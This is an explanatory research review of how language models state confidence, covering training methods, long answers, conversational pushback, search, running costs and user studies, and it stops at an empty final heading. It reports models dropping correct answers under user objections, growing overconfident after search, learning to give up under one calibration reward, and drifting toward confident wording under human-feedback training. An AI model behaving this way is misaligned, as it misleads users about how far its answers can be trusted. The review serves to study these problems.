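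The first argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Training on marked answers has since made small models much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at least on familiar kinds of question. Even hedging every answer equally would warn people that they need to check. The second argument is sound as a point about honesty, but factual calibration still matters more to someone deciding whether to act on an answer. Faithful calibration does have a practical advantage, because methods like Faithful Uncertainty Tuning need no answer key and developers could apply them to questions without marked answers.

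The results for RLMF show that the conflict is real but not inevitable. Liu and colleagues computed a Brier score by comparing intrinsic confidence with correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the score improved from 0.31 to 0.19 while the model also became more faithful. For Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning without self-judgment reached 0.20, and adding self-judgment made the model more faithful but worsened the score to 0.26. At an accuracy of 41%, stating 41% for every answer would score 0.24, so even perfectly faithful hedges would have informed Llama's users less accurately than that fixed percentage.

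## Do the methods hold up in long answers, in conversation and at scale?

Small models can learn to attach a useful confidence score to each sentence of a short factual article, with almost no extra computation at run time. Confidence is harder to state accurately in conversation. It usually becomes less accurate when a user pushes back, and web search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether stated confidence is right for much of the advice people ask for.

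### Ten claims at 90%

Suppose an assistant writes a biography with ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is right is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

The biography contains one error on average, and there is a 65% chance that it contains at least one. If the assistant ended with "I'm 90% sure of this", the figure would be accurate for each claim but far too high for the biography as a whole.

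Errors in a single text are often correlated. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the school and the career wrong together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it has the right person, in which case each claim is 97.5% likely to be right, and a 20% chance of a mix-up, in which case each claim is 60% likely to be right. Each claim still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is now

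$$0.8\times0.975^{10}+0.2\times0.6^{10}\approx 0.62.$$

Even if each of a text's ten claims has a perfectly calibrated score of 90%, those scores give little information about whether the whole text is right. The chance that every claim is right would be 90% if the claims were always right or wrong together, but zero if every such text had exactly one wrong claim.

Correlation also affects how much a reader should trust the other claims after finding a mistake, and separate scores for each claim don't convey this effect. If errors are independent, each of the other nine claims still has a 90% chance of being right. In the example with the mix-up, finding one wrong claim raises the chance of a mix-up from 20% to 80%, and the chance that any other claim is right falls to about 68%.

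### What counts as a claim, and who checks it

Scoring a long answer also requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. One test sentence describes King's College as part of the University of Cambridge, "one of the world's oldest and most prestigious universities". A single score for that sentence has to cover two facts and a judgment about prestige. Splitting the sentence gives more precise scores but takes an extra step, usually with another model. Splitting also changes the measured accuracy. A sentence with one wrong date and four trivial truths counts as one error out of one if it is scored whole, and one out of five if it is split.

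Checking the claims can also introduce errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15 of the verdicts. Without the manual check, DeepSeek would have looked far more overconfident than it was.

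After the corrections, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted 5, and did not settle the other 12. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 92% on the supported claims and 83% on the contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. That is encouraging for a model with no special training, but five errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers rechecked only the claims Sonnet had marked as contradicted, so some of the supported claims may be false.

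### Training long answers

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judged a long answer by how well it helps a reader forecast the answer to a related question. They trained a model to write text that leads to accurate, calibrated forecasts, with phrases such as "I believe" or a percentage where it is unsure. Collecting human forecasts during training would be too expensive, so they used cheaper substitutes.

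The trained model improved the calibration of simulated and human readers' forecasts. Its accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained to be factual. The improvement carried over to science questions and, without retraining, to biographies. This approach measures what matters to users, but it requires questions with known answers, and readers can use a long text to answer many questions that nobody tested.

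*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026) instead trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Another model scores each sentence's accuracy by checking it against web pages or Wikipedia, and the model being trained learns to match that score. One version uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward and a frozen copy of the model as the checker. The other uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer text with GPT-4o's accuracy scores over the same text with random wrong scores.

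They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on paragraphs about subjects from real conversations with chatbots. They tested the models on other subjects from that collection, on biographies of 183 people, and on a long-answer version of PopQA. The table shows Llama's results when it scored fixed texts. The ECE here allows for sentences that are partly right, and the rank correlation measures whether more accurate sentences get higher scores.

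| Method | Chatbot subjects: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation | PopQA: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| Repeated sampling (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, preference optimization | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

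Like the assistant that always states 72%, the untrained model had a low ECE on the chatbot subjects, but its scores had almost no relation to which sentences were accurate. LoVeC had a low ECE on all three test sets and also ranked sentences well. When the models both wrote and scored the text, the ECE was between 0.04 and 0.11.

LUQ, the sampling method, ranked sentences almost as well as LoVeC. Its ECE is high mostly because agreement between samples is on a different scale from accuracy, and a developer could probably correct much of this error with marked examples. The stronger argument for LoVeC is speed. With Gemma, LoVeC finished 792 prompts 20 times faster than LUQ on the same graphics processor, because it writes the scores along with the answer.

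The training did not make answers shorter or less accurate. GPT-4o's checks agreed well with people's. On 312 sentences, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human checkers' scores, which correlated at 0.91 with each other.

A score can depend on the scores before it. When the researchers hid the earlier scores from the model trained with reinforcement learning, the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. The unfamiliar format may explain some of this drop, but the drop also suggests that a bad early score could affect later ones. The tests also used encyclopedia-style paragraphs of about 130 words, which are much easier to check than a page of medical or legal advice.

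### When the user pushes back

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by asking them factual questions and then trying to talk them out of their answers. After the pushback, the ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of nine comparisons, including from 0.22 to 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the user's attitude from the information in the user's message. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, 59.5% of them correctly, and then received different follow-up messages about the same answers.

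| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Change in average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57.0% | −10 points |
| Objects without offering another answer | 30.0% | −16 points |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −17 points |
| Objects and offers the right answer | 84.5% | −15 points |

Stated confidence fell by about the same amount whether accuracy rose by 25 points or fell by 30, so it hardly reflected how the message affected accuracy. But whether confidence falls or rises depends on the model. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after agreement, after objections, and after a simple request to repeat the answer.

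An objection can be real evidence in ordinary use, because users probably object more often to wrong answers. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.6}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

Tran's objections carried no information about whether an answer was right, since every answer received one. The experiment therefore shows how easily an objection sways the model, but not how much its confidence should fall after one in a real conversation.

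Larger models also weigh objections badly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and so were reluctant to change it. Yet the models gave much more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favor, which departs from what probability theory recommends.

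Internal signals can also become less reliable after pushback. Tran trained a probe on Qwen's first answers and did not retrain it. After the user objected and offered a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The probability Qwen assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true remained about as reliable, with an AUROC of 0.85 before the objection and 0.86 after.

A probe can work in later turns if its training covers them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, MTCal, on the model's activations at each turn, and its ECE after pushback was between 0.02 and 0.09 in all nine comparisons. The Brier score improved less. For Llama on trivia, it was 0.200 across the turns with MTCal and 0.222 with the average token probability, so most of the benefit came from correcting the overall level of confidence.

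Letting the model abstain does not solve the problem either. Tran took 81 questions on which Qwen had repeated an error when asked again, and told it to abstain if it was not confident. Qwen abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

### Over many turns

In a long conversation, each useful detail should make the assistant's answer more accurate and its confidence higher. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this on four open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using guessing games and quiz questions that reveal one clue at a time. They compared average confidence with accuracy at each stage.

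Stated confidence was far too high in a game where models had to identify a city from clues. Llama 3.1 70B guessed right in 19% of turns, and its average confidence was off by 66 percentage points. Confidence tended to rise as clues came in, most clearly in Qwen2.5 72B, but it was much too high from the start.

To test whether confidence follows information or only the length of the conversation, the researchers sometimes replaced a clue with an exchange that added no information, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. On average, stated confidence changed little after these exchanges, but it did not respond reliably to real clues either. In the city game, a useful clue raised Llama 3.1 70B's average confidence from 71% to 84% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 69% to 60%.

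Results were often better when the researchers asked whether the clues were enough to show that the guess was the only possible answer, rather than whether the guess was right, and measured the probability of a yes. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, this cut the error from 66 points to 5. However, an empty exchange lowered the estimate from 14% to 3%, although it removed no information. The researchers count this drop as a strength, but an ideal estimate would have stayed the same.

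There is little evidence on commercial assistants. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to elaborate on their own answers over five turns, without challenging them. The models' confidence hardly changed on factual questions. On open-ended questions, Claude's fell from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2's rose by about 3 points. The open-ended results come from only five questions per model.

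The study also reports large changes in ECE that are hard to believe. When Gemini answered the same questions repeatedly in fresh conversations, its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005. Nothing could carry over from one conversation to the next, so the drop more likely comes from how the study scored the answers than from better calibration.

### In other languages

Confident wording is less reliable outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest rate among the languages tested. For the two Llama 3.1 models, the average rates across languages were 39% and 49%, and their strongly worded answers were about as accurate as their hedged ones.

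Fine-tuning in one language can harm calibration in another. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became overconfident in languages with little training text, even when the instruction tuning contained none of those languages and did not improve accuracy in them. A developer who checks calibration only in English would miss this problem. To reduce the overconfidence, the paper proposes label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 100% for the target answer.

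### When the assistant searches

Search makes answers more accurate, but it can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5 3B with and without tools. On a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training with search. On the questions all versions got wrong, average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. Overconfidence across all questions probably still fell, because accuracy rose by much more than confidence did.

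Running code, by contrast, lowered confidence in wrong answers. On the 2024 AIME problems, that confidence fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training with a code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code can fail with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may treat any search results as evidence that its answer is right.

They then trained search agents with a reward for calibration. On new factual questions, the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.441 to 0.150, with no loss of accuracy. The RLCR reward lowered ECE further, to 0.050, but cut accuracy from 40.7% to 24.4%, so the agent had partly learned to give up. Their own reward avoids this by scoring a right answer higher than a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states.

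The effect of a search depends heavily on what it finds. Tran gave four open models one retrieved sentence after they had repeated a wrong answer. A sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of these errors, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to change as many as 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones. An assistant therefore shouldn't be more confident just because it has searched.

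Overconfidence persists in much stronger systems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question-answering agents from six developers, found that the agents routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

### Requests without an answer key

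Many requests to an assistant have no answer that anyone can mark right or wrong, at least when the assistant replies.

Forecasts are the easiest case to check because events eventually settle them. An assistant that gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning can get a Brier score after the election. But judging calibration takes many forecasts. If 80 of 100 independent forecasts made at 80% confidence come true, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The estimate is even less certain when forecasts concern the same election or economy, because they tend to fail together. Good results on one subject also may not apply to another. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that web search helped on economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics, science and technology.

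For questions of interpretation, expert agreement is usually the best available standard. A developer could ask ten lawyers whether a lease allows a tenant to keep a dog. If seven say yes, an assistant that is 70% confident that a lawyer would say yes is well calibrated in that sense. But this doesn't mean that a court is 70% likely to agree, since most of the lawyers may share a mistake. Medical opinions and essay marks have the same problem. Expert panels are also expensive, so they can cover only a small sample of what users ask.

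Contested moral and political questions have no agreed measure of correctness. Experts may disagree because of their values, and a percentage would suggest that there is a factual answer. Personal advice partly shares this problem. If someone takes a new job on an assistant's advice, nobody can observe how staying in the old one would have turned out, and the person's satisfaction may have little to do with the quality of the advice.

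But advice often contains claims that a developer can check. If someone asks whether to sue over a lost deposit, the assistant can give a probability of winning and a range for the likely costs. Whether the dispute is worth the stress depends on the person, so the assistant should explain that trade-off instead of stating a confidence. None of the training methods tested so far teaches a model to separate these parts of an answer. Zhang and colleagues, Xuan and colleagues, and Meyer and colleagues all say their experiments leave out open-ended or subjective requests.

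### What each method costs to run

Suppose a billion people each ask an assistant one question a day. The table compares four ways of producing a confidence for every answer.

| Method | Extra model calls per answer | Extra calls per day | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten further samples | 10, plus comparisons | More than 10 billion | Time to compare the samples, and longer if they can't run in parallel |
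| A second model that adds hedges | 1 | 1 billion | The user waits for the full answer and then for the rewriting |
| A probe | 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| Scores written with the answer | 0 | 0 | A few extra tokens per sentence |

Sampling is by far the most expensive method. With ten extra answers, the developer generates eleven times as much text, and the number of comparisons grows with the answer's length. If a model checks each sentence against each sample separately, a six-sentence answer needs 60 comparisons. Liu and colleagues' method, RLMF, samples repeatedly only during training, not in daily use, but its rewriting step still needs a second model, which can be small and cheap. Users may mind the delay more than the cost, because assistants normally show text as they write it, and the rewriting can't start until the answer is complete.

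Drawing more samples doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates. Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among three further samples on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. The two models made 17 errors in total, and in six of these, all three further samples repeated the mistake.

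A probe or a trained score adds almost no computation per answer, but a developer has to pay for the training and usually repeat it for each new model. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours for the whole LoVeC project. A commercial model would need much more, but the developer could spread the cost over billions of answers.

A developer could also combine the methods. Averaging LoVeC's scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so sampling still adds some information. If the assistant scored every answer itself and took ten further samples only for the 5% it was least confident in, it would generate 500 million extra answers a day instead of 10 billion. However, errors it was confident about would not get the second check.

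## Do users read expressed confidence correctly?

Users only partly understand expressed confidence. They can tell that "very likely" is stronger than "likely", but they differ widely over what either phrase means. The length and style of an answer also affect their trust. A calibrated statement helps only if people interpret it as intended and act on it. But even badly calibrated hedges can improve decisions if they lead people to check answers that are often wrong.

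### What people understand by "likely"

People broadly agree on the order of probability phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read, for example, that Sonia believes it is unlikely to rain today, and estimated how likely she thought rain was. Their average estimates rose steadily as the phrases expressed more confidence.

They agree much less on the number each phrase stands for. The table shows survey results from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

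| Phrase | Median reading | Spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | ±8 |
| Likely | 70% | ±11 |
| Probably | 70% | ±13 |
| About even | 50% | ±5 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | ±17 |

The spread around "highly unlikely" must come mostly from readers who gave it a much higher number, since nobody can go far below 5%.

A 1982 study found even less agreement. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of readers in that study put "likely" between 55% and 85%. If an assistant is correctly 70% sure and writes "likely", the half of readers outside that range would misread its confidence by at least 15 points, making the average error across all readers at least 7.5 points.

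Readers also miss fine distinctions between phrases. When *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* pooled several studies, "fairly likely" averaged 66% and "quite likely" 72%, a difference much smaller than the disagreement over "likely" alone. A developer could avoid some of this by having the assistant use fewer phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people agree closely enough on what "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean for doctors and intelligence analysts to build standard scales on them.

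Readers' own beliefs also affect how they interpret expressed confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which readers assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they believed the statement it came with. The effect was much larger in language models than in people. That is a problem for research on hedging, which often uses a model to judge how confident a sentence sounds.

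### Numbers are ambiguous too

Users may not know what a confidence percentage measures, even though it avoids the ambiguity of a word like "likely". For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence displays. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

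These readings have very different consequences. If 85% of the claims in a long answer are right, the chance that all of them are right may be close to zero. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" will also check less than someone who expects about one answer in seven to be wrong.

Most of the eight still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. Some said percentages were vague unless the assistant explained where they came from. One suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer and asking the user to check them. A sample of eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is, but their answers show that people can interpret an unexplained percentage in several ways.

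### A label beside the answer

Warren and colleagues then tested confidence displays on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong and came with one of five displays or none. Four of the displays expressed high or low confidence: a label, a more prominent label in a bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), and a sentence in the answer with source icons. The fifth showed only the icons.

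Some of the wrong answers contained serious errors. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average, compared with 3.78 for right answers. Low stated confidence should have been a strong warning, but answers with it still averaged 3.62, compared with 3.77 for answers with high stated confidence, a difference of less than 4% of the scale.

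Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The choice of display no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while the correctness of the answer had a very large one. Stated confidence can still be useful, because it is meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and outside an experiment they may never find out.

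The small effect before the reveal is more worrying, but the setting probably contributed to it. People saw only one conversation, so they couldn't compare confidence levels, and they had no decision to make. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways users checked an answer; they more often searched online or looked at the sources.

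### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

Confidence wording had a stronger effect when people saw many answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each participant 40 questions, each with a model's answer. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia.

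The first participants saw the models' default explanations. Later participants saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence, then analyzed only the cases in which the phrase matched that confidence. The table compares the model's confidence with the readers' estimates.

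| | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities separated them much better, so the explanations left out information that readers could have used. Matching the explanations' wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and token probabilities, even with only three levels of confidence.

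The readers' ECE is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who had correctly learned to expect 85% accuracy would therefore look badly overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

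The figures for matched wording are probably a little too good, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which is still better than with default explanations. But no participant used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously.

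Across the three models, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one, and a third version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. When an assistant hedges, a long explanation may therefore weaken the hedge's effect on readers.

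Matched wording improved participants' estimates of the model's accuracy but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They had little specialist knowledge, so a warning that an answer was doubtful was useful only as a reason to look elsewhere.

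### Conversational style

Features unrelated to accuracy can also raise trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

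Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make users more skeptical. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust on its own. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. When the check was optional, nearly half clicked. These people may already have been more skeptical, so the comparison may overstate the check's effect. Still, the result fits the other evidence that general warnings change little.

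Access to AI advice can make people less willing to admit they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which the share of people who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. For accuracy to fall that far, the advice must have been mostly wrong, so the result shows the effect of bad advice rather than of AI advice in general. However, users most need an assistant to express doubt when its advice is wrong.

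### Do hedges make people more careful?

The clearest evidence that users read expressed confidence correctly comes from a 2024 experiment, which Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used as a model for their own in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. In the 2024 experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on only four questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was right.

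People whose AI assistant never hedged answered 64% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 73% when the assistant used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and to 68% when it used impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems", though the latter increase was too small to rule out chance. People without the AI did best, at 74%, so hedging reduced the harm from an unreliable assistant but didn't make the assistant useful.

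Hedges made people less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows how often people who saw hedges on some answers reached the right conclusion when an answer was hedged and when it was not.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

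A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. If a share $a$ of the hedged answers are right, the average gain is

$$8.4(1-a)-3.0a,$$

which is positive when $a$ is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and they would differ for people who couldn't search the web. But they explain how random hedges could help in this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong. The same hedges on an assistant that is right 95% of the time would do more harm than good. To help there, the hedges would have to fall mostly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

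More detailed confidence displays don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without confidence information and between 62% and 65% with it. Word-by-word highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Participants who saw scores for each step opened the AI's links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and made fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants judged the answer from the scores instead of looking for outside evidence.

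That would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often too high even when the answer is wrong. They deliberately did not select answers with reliable scores, so their experiment tested typical confidence displays, not calibrated ones. It had 48 people in each group, so it could also have missed a small benefit.

Highlighting also had mixed results in a study cited by Warren and colleagues. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

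### Do people prefer a confident assistant?

People tend to prefer a confident chatbot when they don't yet know whether its answer is right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people generally rated the chatbot more favorably when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. In the 2024 experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges improved accuracy the most, but they also lowered people's willingness to rely on the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges did not lower it.

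Users do not always prefer the most confident wording. When 156 people played the word game Codenames with simulated advice from a language model, medium uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either high or low uncertainty.

People also dislike confident mistakes once they discover them. One teenager interviewed by Warren and colleagues expected to be "very mad" after such an error and probably to stop using AI. Another participant thought a low-confidence warning would make an error easier to accept. In the experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after the reveal when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, and by 0.41 when it had expressed low confidence. Some of the difference may only reflect that trust in the confident answers was higher to begin with.

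Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to have assistants understate their confidence. This would limit resentment, but if an assistant calls too many good answers doubtful, users may learn to ignore its warnings. Developers who collect ratings right after each answer will have an incentive to overstate confidence instead, because most raters won't yet have discovered the errors. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback produces overly convincing answers partly because raters prefer confident answers and long, detailed explanations. Reward models' bias towards confident wording fits this explanation.

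### How accurate does stated confidence need to be?

Stated confidence helps when it leads someone to make a better decision, and that often requires less than perfect calibration. Suppose checking an answer costs $k$, acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, and a check always finds the error. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L>k,\quad\text{or}\quad p<1-\frac{k}{L}.$$

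Miscalibration matters when it moves an answer across the user's threshold for checking. If a check takes five minutes and a mistake would waste fifty, the user should check any answer that is less than 90% likely to be correct. Stating 80% when the real figure is 70% does no harm here, because the user should check either way. But if the assistant states 95% when the real figure is 80%, it leads the user to skip a worthwhile check.

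The confidence needed to skip checking an answer rises with the stakes. For a drug dose, where a mistake could be thousands of times worse than the inconvenience of checking, it would be above 99.9%, and no current assistant can justify claiming that much confidence. Users say they most want to know an assistant's confidence on health questions, but they should check answers to the most dangerous of these even when the stated confidence is high. For those questions, a good display would direct users to a reliable source.

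For less dangerous questions, imperfect confidence can save a lot of effort. The assistant described earlier stated 90% confidence on 60 answers and 60% on the other 40, and got 28 of the 100 wrong. A user with time to check 40 answers would find 16 of the 28 errors by checking the less confident ones. With the perfectly calibrated assistant, which always stated 72%, the user would have to choose at random and would find about 11. The overconfident assistant's stated confidence is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to check.

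To get this benefit, the user has to notice the difference between the two levels, understand that they refer to the chance that an answer is right, and have a practical way to check it. A few clearly different levels would probably work better for most people than exact percentages, as long as the assistant attaches them to particular claims and explains what they mean. The display also has to prompt users to check doubtful answers, whereas the step-by-step scores seem to have replaced checking. Developers can only find out whether a design prompts checking by watching people use it, preferably over weeks of ordinary use. The experiments described here each gave people between one and 40 answers, too few to learn how far to trust a particular assistant's "probably".

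## Is it too early to press developers for calibrated assistants?

It is too early to demand that assistants be calibrated in every conversation, because nobody could check whether a developer had complied. But developers can already publish calibration results and stop rewarding guesses. Other demands, such as that assistants give a meaningful confidence number on request or hedge by default in a way that matches their internal confidence, fall between these in feasibility.

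### The case for waiting

No researcher has shown that a method for calibrating stated confidence works across open-ended chat. Without a proven method, a developer under pressure may do whatever improves its test score, such as making the assistant hedge every answer or training it to state numbers that fit the test questions. Either could be worse for users than no stated confidence, because people learn to ignore constant hedges, and numbers fitted to a test may mislead on other questions.

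The research group Forethought warns in *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) that developers who can't tell good output from bad may optimize a tool for the wrong thing without noticing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Forethought also warns of "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption builds more trust, so a mediocre early tool can remain dominant after better ones appear. A confidence percentage beside every answer could win users' trust this way before it was accurate.

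Some researchers who study stated confidence urge similar caution. Meyer and colleagues got encouraging results on short biographical claims, but warn that displayed confidence can falsely reassure users, especially on subjects the tests didn't cover. They want larger studies of long answers, with independent checking, before developers rely on a confidence score for each claim. Zhang and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models, say nobody should present high stated confidence as a calibrated probability without validating it for the task and setting. Users may not make this distinction, since some take high confidence to mean an answer needs no checking.

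Pressure could also divert engineers from research, such as working out what it means for legal advice to be correct, to tuning confidence displays for public rankings. Waiting might also make the work easier, because Forethought expects that AI will let anyone with enough computing power build strong tools of this kind quickly. And better models may need calibration less. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI that does well on some tasks and unexpectedly badly on others, concludes that calibration adds less value as a model becomes more reliable. But this also means that calibration is most valuable now, while assistants still make many mistakes.

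These are good reasons not to demand a confidence figure beside every answer, but much weaker reasons not to publish test results, since publishing them doesn't change what users see in the chat.

### The case for pressing now

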